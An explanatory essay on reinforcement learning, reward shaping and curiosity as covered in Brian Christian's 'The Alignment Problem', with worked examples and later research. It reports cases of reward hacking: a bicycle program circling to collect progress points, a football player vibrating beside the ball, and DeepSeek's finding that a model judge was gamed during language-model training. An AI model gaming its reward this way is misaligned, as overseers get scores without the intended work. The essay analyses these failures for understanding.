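# Reinforcement Learning, Reward Shaping and Curiosity in Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem"

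## The book, and learning from reward from Thorndike to dopamine

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Psychologists studied it in animals long before computer scientists built it into machines. It is the subject of the middle part of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (Norton, October 2020), a popular history of machine learning and of the attempt to make its products do what people want. Christian, an American writer with a degree in computer science and philosophy, tells the stories of about a hundred researchers in three parts: "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity". "Agency" has three chapters. "Reinforcement" is about how a learner can improve from reward alone, and whether brains do this in the same way as machines. "Shaping" starts with the psychologist B. F. Skinner and covers what to do when reward comes too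 rarely to learn from. "Curiosity" is about why animals and programs explore when novelty or surprise is the only reward.

### Reward, policy and value

Suppose a rat is in a maze with food at the far end. The reward function is the rule that gives the rat a number for what happens at each step, such as 1 for reaching the food and 0 for everything else. The rat's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as turning left at one junction and going straight at another. The value of a junction is the total future reward the rat can expect from there if it follows its policy, usually with later reward counted for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less. If γ is 0.9, a junction from which the rat reaches the food on its third step has a value of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A junction one step nearer has a value of 0.9.

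A rat in a maze can take a wrong turn early on and notice nothing until it meets a wall many steps later. Working out which of its choices was the mistake is called the credit-assignment problem. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which tied reinforcement learning to the brain chemical dopamine, introduces the problem with this kind of maze.

Learning from labelled examples, or supervised learning, avoids the problem. Christian explained to Wiblin and Harris (2021), in episode *#92* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a neural network sees a picture, guesses "cat", and immediately gets the right answer, so the training procedure can adjust the network after every example. The rat gets a score instead of the right answer, perhaps after a long series of steps, and each turn it takes also changes what it will see next.

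### From puzzle boxes to an actor and a critic

The scientific history starts with Edward Thorndike, who watched cats escape from puzzle boxes around the end of the nineteenth century. His law of effect, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) summarise it in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, holds that actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely and actions with unpleasant outcomes less likely. This describes the rat's progress well enough if the food is behind the first door, but it doesn't explain how the rat learns from a wrong turn it made ten steps earlier.

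Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the 1950s, contained part of an answer. It scored each board position, searched some moves ahead, and then adjusted its scoring to bring the original score closer to the score from the search. It could therefore learn in the middle of a game.

Reinforcement learning also drew on the work of Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher. He argued in 1972 that organisms are maximisers, pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain with no set point at which they stop. Many scientists thought instead that organisms seek equilibrium, as a thermostat does. According to SuperSummary's guide to *The Alignment Problem*, Klopf applied his idea to everything from single cells to whole societies.

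Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton took up Klopf's idea and split the learner's job in two. In the book's words, as quoted by SuperSummary, the actor "would learn to take good actions" and the critic "would learn to predict future rewards". The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates value. The split helps because a change in the critic's estimate can serve as immediate feedback for the actor. If the rat turns left and the estimate jumps, the actor can make "left" more likely at that junction even though the food is still far away. Schultz and colleagues describe a cruder scheme, in which the learner keeps doing the same thing while events turn out better than predicted and otherwise picks a new action at random. They say this accounts for how bees forage among flowers with variable yields.

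All of this depends on the critic having decent estimates, and it has to learn those too.

### Learning a guess from a later guess

Animal experiments had already shown that prediction matters more than pairing. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, with food following as before, and the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Although the sound and food repeatedly occur together, the light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error left to learn from. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 expressed this as a formula, but it treated each trial as a single unit and did not represent the timing of events within it.

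Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s, works moment by moment. In the interview, Christian illustrates it with a weather forecast. On Monday you think there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and on Tuesday you think the chance is 60%. Tuesday's guess is probably better because it uses later information, so you can learn before Friday that Monday's guess was probably too high.

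In symbols, let s be the situation now, s′ the situation one step later, V the current estimate of value, and r any reward received in between. Then:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α × error

The quantity in the first line is the temporal-difference error, the gap between an earlier prediction of future reward and the better-informed one a step later, counting any reward received between them. The second line moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far. In the forecast example, rain on Friday counts as a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. No reward arrives between Monday and Tuesday, so the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. With α at 0.5, the estimate for a similar Monday falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

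In a simple example, a light is followed by a drop of juice worth 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value just before it stays at 0. Each trial has two errors. When the light comes on, the error is V(light) − 0. When the juice arrives, no further reward is expected in that trial, so the error is 1 − V(light). This second error updates V(light).

| Trial | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | V(light) afterwards |
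|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.969 |
| 6 (no juice) | 0.969 | −0.969 | 0.484 |

On the first trial, the whole prediction error occurs when the juice arrives. By the fifth, nearly all of it occurs when the light comes on, although the amount of juice hasn't changed. On the sixth, the light raises the estimate of future reward as usual, but no juice comes, so the error is strongly negative at the moment the juice was due.

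The same process works through longer chains of events, which is how the method handles credit assignment. If a bell reliably came before the light, the error at the light would raise the value of the bell, and in time the error would occur at the bell instead. In the maze, value spreads backwards from the food, junction by junction, until the critic can detect a wrong turn as soon as the rat makes it.

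### What the monkeys' neurons did

Physiologists had no such theory in mind when they began recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the early 1980s. Loss of dopamine causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, and the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi said in a podcast from The Transmitter (2024) that in his early studies Wolfram Schultz was looking for signals related to movement. Other evidence connected dopamine with reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways associated with dopamine neurons, often choosing this over food, and animals on dopamine-blocking drugs are slower to learn to press a bar for a pellet.

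In one of the tasks that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got juice. The experimenters recorded the impulses of single dopamine neurons throughout. Before training, most neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came when the light turned on, and the juice, now expected, produced no change in firing. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its background rate at the time the juice should have come. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved in these ways.

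Peter Dayan and Read Montague were postdoctoral researchers in Terry Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute when they saw the results from Schultz's group, according to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*. They recognised the same pattern as in the rows of the table above.

Christian calls the earlier situation a riddle, because the signal was not exactly reward and not exactly surprise. The neurons couldn't simply be signalling reward, because in a trained monkey they responded to a light, which has no taste or calories, and no longer to the juice. Surprise could explain both facts, but not why the neurons went quiet when expected juice didn't arrive, which is also surprising. Puffs of air to the hand, another unpleasant surprise, didn't produce the usual burst either. A temporal-difference error fits all three patterns because it is positive when things go better than expected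 and negative when they go worse. The fit isn't perfect even in the 1997 paper, since novel stimuli also set the neurons off for a few presentations.

Schultz and colleagues also simulated the algorithm, with two cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over training, the simulated response moved from the reward to the earlier cue, and it dipped sharply at step 60 when they left out the reward partway through. They had to give the model a separate adjustable weight for every delay after a cue so that it could track the time since each one. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain would keep time like that.

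### Is this still the accepted account?

Christian told Wiblin and Harris in 2021 that the details were complicated but that this was "still the accepted story for the role of the dopamine system". That was a fair report of majority opinion. Dudhabhate and Costa, who are not defenders of the theory, write that the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. It holds across species, tasks and recording methods. There is also causal evidence. In a 2013 blocking experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine neurons in rats when the food was fully predicted and there should have been no error. The rats then learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored.

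But published research already disputed the standard theory when the book came out. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments that also triggered dopamine neurons artificially in rats. The standard theory predicts that the cues before the stimulation should have gained value, but they did not. The rats instead learned which event followed which. This suggests that dopamine is a teaching signal for associations in general, and that wrong predictions about value are only one kind of error it signals.

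Other findings extend the theory rather than replace it. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ in how optimistic their predictions are. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1 with equal chance. A neuron that gives equal weight to positive errors (more reward than predicted) and negative errors (less than predicted) will settle on a prediction of 0.5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight will settle on 0.75, and one with the opposite bias on 0.25. A reward of 0.5 then produces a negative error in the neuron that predicts 0.75 and a positive error in the one that predicts 0.25. A population of such neurons can encode the whole distribution of possible rewards, while the classic version of the theory represents only the average. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) lists the evidence: neurons switch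 from negative to positive errors at different reward sizes, they weigh the two kinds of error differently, these two properties are correlated, and researchers can decode the distribution of rewards from them. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) adds similar results from single neurons in the primate cortex.

Dopamine neurons also don't all do the same job. The classic pattern is clearest in those that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) finds that dopamine in another target region, the dorsolateral striatum, signals an error computed from only part of the animal's prediction.

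The most direct challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn by looking backwards. A child who gets an ice cream can ask what came before it, and remember the bell of the van. That is easier than tracking what follows every one of the countless sounds in the street. In this model the stored quantity is how often the cue precedes the reward. The animal then converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

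P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The two probabilities can differ greatly. If a bell precedes every reward but only one bell in ten is followed by a reward, the backward probability is 100% and the forward probability is 10%. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning and does not carry a prediction error.

Since then each side has produced strong experiments. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave mice extra rewards on top of those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came unannounced, the mice licked less in anticipation at the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. The backward-looking model has trouble explaining this difference, because in both cases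 the original cue now precedes a smaller share of the rewards. The temporal-difference account explains the first result naturally, because unannounced rewards give the waiting period some value, so the cue is less of an improvement on it. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine tracks prediction errors relative to what the animal believes is going on in the task. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard has also traced the calculation of the error in mice to a circuit of just two types of neuron, according to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

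On the other side, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had about a minute between trials and needed 94 trials on average to learn. The other had ten minutes and needed fewer than nine. Total training time was about the same, so the first group's extra trials didn't speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same tenfold difference, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The obvious confounds don't explain the difference. For example, mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, still learned slowly. The backward-looking model predicts that learning per reward is proportional to the time between rewards, because it updates its main memory only when a reward arrives and has to learn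 more from each reward when rewards are rare.

In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α is a free setting, so the theory doesn't predict such a rule. This is a serious flaw, though it may be fixable. When Burke and colleagues scaled α by the time between rewards, a temporal-difference model came much closer to the behaviour, but it still needed more total training time when rewards were further apart and got the final dopamine response wrong. Their own rule was also inaccurate when trials were an hour apart, predicting learning in 1.3 trials when the mice took 3.6.

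The same laboratory has tested a stranger prediction. If the memory is "this reward comes after that cue", then repeating the cue without the reward should leave it intact, and only rewards that arrive without the cue should erase it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, found this in mice. After ordinary extinction, in which a tone was no longer followed by reward, the animals relearned the tone within a few trials. When a different tone was still rewarded during extinction, they relearned the first one as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never did. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of those other rewards protected the old memory. The erasure worked even when the rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to the tone, which is hard to reconcile with models in which the animal decides during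 extinction whether to keep the memory. The paper also suggests that learning about one cue can carry over to another, since the first tone took longer to extinguish while the other was still rewarded. This might have helped sustain the response to the original cue in the experiment of Qian and colleagues when a second cue announced the extra rewards.

Christian's sentence now needs to be narrower. The three firing patterns of 1997 still hold, and any replacement theory has to reproduce them. It is an open question what computation produces them and whether it concerns value alone. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm that will either improve the temporal-difference framework considerably or drop it. Costa has a stake in this because he has published evidence for one of the alternatives, but the experiments of the past two years make "the accepted story"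 too strong for the dopamine system as a whole. The outcome does not affect temporal-difference learning as a method for machines.

### Where the reward comes from

Both camps are arguing about how a learner comes to predict and pursue the reward, r. The equations take r as given, and the update rule works equally well whatever the reward function rewards. A thirsty monkey values juice without anyone arranging it, but in engineered systems, as Schultz and colleagues observe, the equivalents of reward and punishment depend on design goals.

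When Wiblin asked how reinforcement learning can go wrong, Christian began with the problem of choosing a reward. The designer has some behaviour in mind and must find a reward that will produce it in a learner that maximises that reward. Christian described this as a double optimisation problem and an extremely difficult one. The temporal-difference error doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward, because it measures whether the learner predicted its reward correctly, and a learner that has mastered the wrong reward will predict it very well.

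## Sparse rewards and reward shaping

One way to avoid a badly chosen reward is to reward only the final result, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else. But a beginner may never win. A reward is called sparse when random behaviour almost never earns it.

Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A learner that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. At ten seconds an attempt, the first reward takes about four months of continuous practice. If the task needs twelve correct choices, the first reward takes more than five years.

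The learner learns nothing from the failed attempts. In temporal-difference learning, if every value starts at 0 and no reward arrives, every error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so no estimate changes. An attempt with nine correct choices and one mistake gets the same score as an attempt with ten mistakes.

A very simple signal can be enough if the beginner receives it often. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen that learned to balance a simulated bicycle with only a punishment for falling over as feedback. In the first 151 rides of one run it never got further than 7 metres, so it was punished often. After about 500 falls, on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Riding to a particular place is much harder to learn this way, because a beginner that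 falls within 7 metres never finds out that the place is worth reaching.

### Skinner's bowling pigeon

During the Second World War, B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide bombs by pecking at an image of the target. The food company General Mills sponsored his secret laboratory, which was on the top floor of a flour mill. Christian writes that one day Skinner and his colleagues decided to teach a pigeon to bowl. They set up a miniature alley with a wooden ball and toy pins, and planned to give the bird food as soon as it swiped at the ball. The pigeon never swiped, and they eventually ran out of patience.

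So they rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just looking at the ball, and then selected responses that came closer to an actual swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of the box. Two of Skinner's researchers, Marian and Keller Breland, were so impressed that they left academic psychology and started an animal-training company.

The term shaping comes from Skinner's method. Christian defines it, as quoted by SuperSummary, as a way of instilling complex behaviour with simple rewards, by rewarding "a series of successive approximations of that behavior". Because the approximations form a series, looking at the ball earned food only until the pigeon could do better. Skinner was watching and could raise the standard whenever he liked, but a programmer who writes a reward function and leaves the computer running has to anticipate that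 the program may keep collecting rewards for an early step.

### Easier tasks and extra rewards

Christian covers two ways to bring shaping to machines. One is a curriculum, in which the learner practises easier versions of the task first. His example is a 2017 project at Berkeley in which a robot learned to fit a washer onto a bolt by starting near the end of the job. In the technical paper, *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* by Carlos Florensa and colleagues, the robots were simulated. The researchers supplied one position in which the task was complete. The algorithm tried starting positions nearby, kept those from which the robot sometimes succeeded, and worked outwards.

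The ten-choice task shows why this helps. A learner that starts just before the last choice succeeds by luck one time in four. Once it has learned that choice, the trainer starts it one choice earlier, and its chance is again one in four. If a single success were enough to learn each choice, the whole task would take about 40 attempts instead of a million. The reward function stays the same, so the curriculum adds no new way to score points. But the trainer must be able to put the learner close to success, which is easier in a simulator than in most real situations.

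The other method keeps the task the same and adds a shaping reward (also called a pseudoreward), an extra reward for steps towards the goal. This needs no special starting positions, but it changes what the learner is maximising.

David Andre and Astro Teller used both methods for Darwin United, their entry in the simulated football league at RoboCup 1998. The players were programs that evolved. Teams with better scores left more descendants, whose code combined their parents' code with mutations. This isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but it has the same sparsity problem. In a longer version of their paper, Andre and Teller call scoring even once "a needle in a haystack search problem".

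Their curriculum got harder in stages. A team first had to score within 30 seconds on an empty field. Next it faced players who stood still and kicked the ball upfield whenever it came near, and then the 1997 champions. A team that scored against the champions could play other successful evolved teams.

*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes giving the programs credit within each game for approaching the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving about at all, scoring and winning. Each item outweighed all the less important ones combined. Approaching the ball counted for at most a thousandth of a point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, the small credits hardly mattered. Darwin United won one game, drew one and lost one, and finished in the middle of the standings.

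### The bicycle that went in circles

After the balancing experiment, Jette Randløv and her supervisor Preben Alstrøm gave the bicycle a destination and added points for progress towards it. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that the researchers came back after a long weekend to find the program "riding the bike in circles as quickly as possible". It earned points during the half of each circle when it was heading towards the goal and lost none when it was heading away.

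The original 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, supports the main point. Randløv and Alstrøm write that they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and that it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They also explain, as Christian does not, that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle. The paper doesn't mention the long weekend, and "as quickly as possible" can't be right, because the program controlled the handlebars and the rider's lean but could not pedal faster. The failure also came early in the project. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), the finished program reached a target 1,000 metres away.

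The football story is less well documented. According to SuperSummary's retelling of the book, Andre and Teller's shaping reward led a player to vibrate beside the ball, collecting reward instead of playing. Neither version of their paper mentions this. Ng, Harada and Russell, who heard the story from Andre and Teller in person, report it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). In their account, a program that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stay next to it and touch it as often as possible.

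That is good evidence that the vibrating happened, since the people who saw it were the source. But the scoring system they published can't have caused it. That system caps the credit for approaching the ball, and in the longer version a kick counts only if the ball rolls out of kicking range, so a vibrating player would have earned almost nothing. The kick rule seems to have been added afterward to fix the vibrating, although Andre and Teller don't say so.

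### Why potential-based rewards are safe to add

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell wanted to know which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a potential, written Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every situation. For the bicycle, Φ could be how many metres nearer the target it is than at the start. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′, it gets an extra reward of

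γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The name comes from physics, and height on a hill is a good comparison. A walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, however long the walk.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step by one more factor of γ:

Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

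The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. This is true on every path that chance events could produce. Every policy's score from that starting point therefore moves by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best.

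With γ = 1 and one point per metre, a bicycle that rides 10 metres towards the target and 10 metres back earns 10 points for the approach and 0 for the retreat under the faulty rule, or 10 points a lap. If the target is 1,000 metres away and arriving is worth 100 points, a straight ride earns 1,100 points. The circling bicycle matches that total after 110 laps and exceeds it with every further lap. Under the corrected rule, it earns 10 points for the approach and loses 10 for the retreat, so a lap earns 0.

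In the interview, Christian describes the remedy as subtracting as many points for moving away as were given for moving closer. This is right when γ is 1. Discounting leaves a small loophole, because the penalty comes later than the reward and so counts for less. If γ is 0.9 and each half of the lap takes one step, the bicycle gains 10 points and then loses 10 × 0.9, or 9, for a net gain of 1 point a lap. The γ in the formula removes this gain. The approach now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and the retreat loses 10, which is discounted to 9, so the lap is again worth 0.

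When γ is 1, the leftover term doesn't shrink, so the proof requires that the task end and that every ending have the same potential. Otherwise, an agent whose bicycle fell over 10 metres short of the target would keep 990 points for its progress.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: a shaping reward of any other form will change the best policy in at least some environments. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the converse assumes the environment could be almost anything, and that the theorem goes back in part to work by Evan Porteus in 1975. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to potentials that change over time, which gives a designer some of Skinner's freedom to move the standard during training. A designer who knows the environment can safely make more changes, such as doubling every reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full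 set of safe changes for any given task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance can draw the learner into a dead end beside the food, where it may stay for a long time. The ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy. The learner's total reward at each step is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference error. Its average is 0 for the best action and negative for any other, so the learner gets immediate feedback on every mistake. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the learner. In practice the potential is a rough guess at them, and the theorem guarantees that a bad guess won't change which policy is best.

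### Is it enough to reward states?

Christian draws a general lesson from this work: "you need to reward states of the environment, not actions of the agent". He illustrates it with the daughter of Tom Griffiths, his co-author on an earlier book. When she was very young, she swept some dirt off the floor with a toy brush and pan and put it in the bin. After Griffiths praised her sweeping, she tipped the dirt back onto the floor and swept it up again for more praise. Christian says Griffiths should have praised how clean the floor was.

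The slogan is right about the main fault, which is that praise for sweeping has no matching penalty for spilling, just as the bicycle lost no reward by riding away. But it is less precise than the theorem, and a designer who followed it literally could still go wrong. In the kitchen, the result depends on when the praise comes. If Griffiths admired the clean floor each time his daughter finished sweeping, she could still spill the dirt and earn the praise again. Under the theorem, spilling the dirt would lose her as much reward as sweeping it up had gained.

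Another problem is that a learner that gets a bonus at every step it spends in a good state may earn more by staying there than by reaching the goal. Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every second within 20 metres of the target, and arriving earns 100 points and ends the ride. This bonus follows the slogan, since being near the target is a state and not an action. Without discounting, a bicycle that circles 15 metres away for an hour collects 3,600 points, while one that rides straight in gets little more than 100. Discounting helps only if it is steep enough. With a discount factor of γ per second, an endless stream of 1 point a second is worth 1/(1 − γ), so circling earns more than arriving once γ rises above about 0.99.

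The mistake is to treat value as reward. Being near the target is valuable because of what it leads to, so the learner should not be rewarded for it every second. It should instead be rewarded for changes of state, and lose that reward if it reverses them. With γ = 1 and a potential of 1 inside the 20-metre zone and 0 outside it, the bicycle gains 1 point when it enters the zone, gains nothing while it stays, and loses 1 point when it leaves.

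Even a perfect potential can't fix a flawed original reward. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the designer's reward is still the best after shaping, even when that policy is terrible. If Griffiths judges the floor by the dirt he can see, his daughter's best policy may be to sweep the dirt under the rug, and shaping with a sensible potential would help her learn to do that sooner.

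### Rewarding a language model's reasoning

Wiblin summarised the principle by saying you have to focus on "outcomes, not process", and Christian agreed. People who train language models to reason now face this choice. They can reward a model only when its final answer to a maths problem is correct, or they can also score each step of its working. Scoring the steps gives more frequent feedback but also gives the model more ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

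Rewarding outcomes alone works better than the ten-choice calculation might suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of its reasoning model R1, with rewards only for correct final results and for setting out the answer in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Learning didn't stall because the model already got about one answer in six right before this training, so the reward wasn't sparse. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps but gave it up because steps were hard to define and check, and using a model as the judge led to reward hacking, meaning high scores obtained in ways that defeat the purpose of the scoring.

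But step rewards can work if they measure progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2025), by Amrith Setlur and colleagues, scores each step by how much it changes a separate model's chance of reaching the correct answer from there. This method needed five to six times fewer samples than training on a scorer of final answers alone, and its accuracy was more than 6% higher. If the estimates are exact, the score is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 1, where Φ is the separate model's chance of success. A model therefore gets credit only once for a useful step that it makes, undoes and makes again.

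## Curiosity as a reward

Designers need to know what progress looks like to create shaping rewards or a curriculum. Christian's chapter "Curiosity" is about learners that can learn with less help because they have intrinsic motivation, meaning they generate their own reward, for example when they see something new or fail to predict what happens next.

### A game with no early points

In February 2015 the London company DeepMind published a program called DQN (deep Q-network) that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that it could play 60 games, most of them at a superhuman level. The DQN paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, reports results for 49 games. On 29 of them DQN got more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, the paper's threshold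 for human-level play and a lower standard than superhuman play. Christian's figure of 60 may come from a 2016 DeepMind study that used 60 games.

DQN's score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was zero. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key worth 100 points.

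Christian presents DQN as having had nothing to learn from, which is nearly right. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a program pressing buttons at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. At that rate, random play would have found it a hundred times or more in the 200 million frames of DQN's training. That was too seldom for DQN, but a later program with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497 points after about ten times as many frames, so more training alone solves part of the problem.

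People manage with far less practice, and Christian says this is partly because they want to know what is in the next room. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in the 1950s and 1960s that novelty, surprise and uncertainty can drive exploration without food or any other outside reward. In 1964 Robert Fantz reported that babies looked less and less at a picture he kept showing them, and more at new ones beside it. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz found in 2007 that preschool children don't always prefer a new toy. They showed the children a toy with two levers and two pop-up puppets. Children who had only seen both levers pressed together couldn't tell which lever did what, and they tended to go on playing with that toy even when a new one was available.

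### Rewarding novelty

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count visits. On its Nth visit to a situation, the agent gets a bonus of β/√N, where β (beta) is a small constant. With β at 0.05, the first visit earns 0.05 and the hundredth earns 0.005. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an estimate made from N observations also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Counting fails in a video game because the exact same screen hardly ever comes up twice, so nearly every count stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. They trained a model to say how probable any given screen is, based on the screens so far. Let ρ (rho) be the probability it gives a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability it gives the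 same screen immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N earlier sightings among n screens, these would be

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose one look at a screen raises its probability from 2% to 3%. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, so the screen is still fairly new and earns a bonus of about 0.036. If the probability only rises from 2% to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is a tenth as large. (Real screens have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.)

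After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. By 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Christian overstates this result when he says the agent could "play most of the game", because the game has three levels and the 15 rooms were among the 24 in the first. As well as adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues changed how the agent learned values, mixing in the total reward it went on to collect in each game. Without that change, the agent still explored widely, but its performance soon collapsed.

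This bonus isn't one of the safe shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, since an agent earns reward for entering a room and loses none for leaving it. The agent could circle through rooms to collect the bonus, as the bicycle circled for its progress points. But the bonus shrinks with every lap, and by the 10,000th visit it is a hundredth of its original size. A bonus can also shrink too fast, as in a comparison across 60 games where β/N did worse after 200 million frames than the slower-shrinking β/√N.

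### Rewarding surprise

The other approach has the agent predict the next screen and rewards it more the larger its error. The agent therefore goes where it predicts badly, which is usually somewhere new. As it learns, the error and the reward both fall, so it moves on. Wiblin described this as two opposing systems, one trying to predict everything and the other looking for things the first can't predict.

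Predicting every pixel is a poor version of this. Leaves blowing in the wind are almost impossible to predict and usually irrelevant, yet they would produce large errors forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, dealt with this by having the agent predict only a summary of the screen. At each step:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the screens before and after the agent's action into two lists of 288 numbers.
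2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the first list and the action, and predicts the second list.
4. The agent's reward is proportional to the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

The second step filters out the leaves. Their movement doesn't help predict which button the agent pressed, so the training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

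Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze in the video game *Doom*, where the only reward was 1 point for finding a vest. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest, a standard agent never learned to find it and the curious agent always did. The researchers then covered 40% of the screen with white noise. The curious agent still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. When the agents started 350 steps away, the curious agent found the vest in about two-thirds of runs and the other two never found it.

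They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it could already predict. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent never got across, so it never received any reward for what was on the other side, which made the pit another sparse-reward problem.

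### Playing without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used surprise as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got no score and no signal that a game had ended. With Pathak's encoder, they still scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Seeking surprise led to good play in *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern and losing resets the wall to one the agent has seen many times.

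This is weaker evidence for curiosity in general than it looks. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and score tend to go together. Few real environments are designed this way. Even in some of the games, novelty and score didn't go together, and the curious agent sometimes did worse than an agent acting at random.

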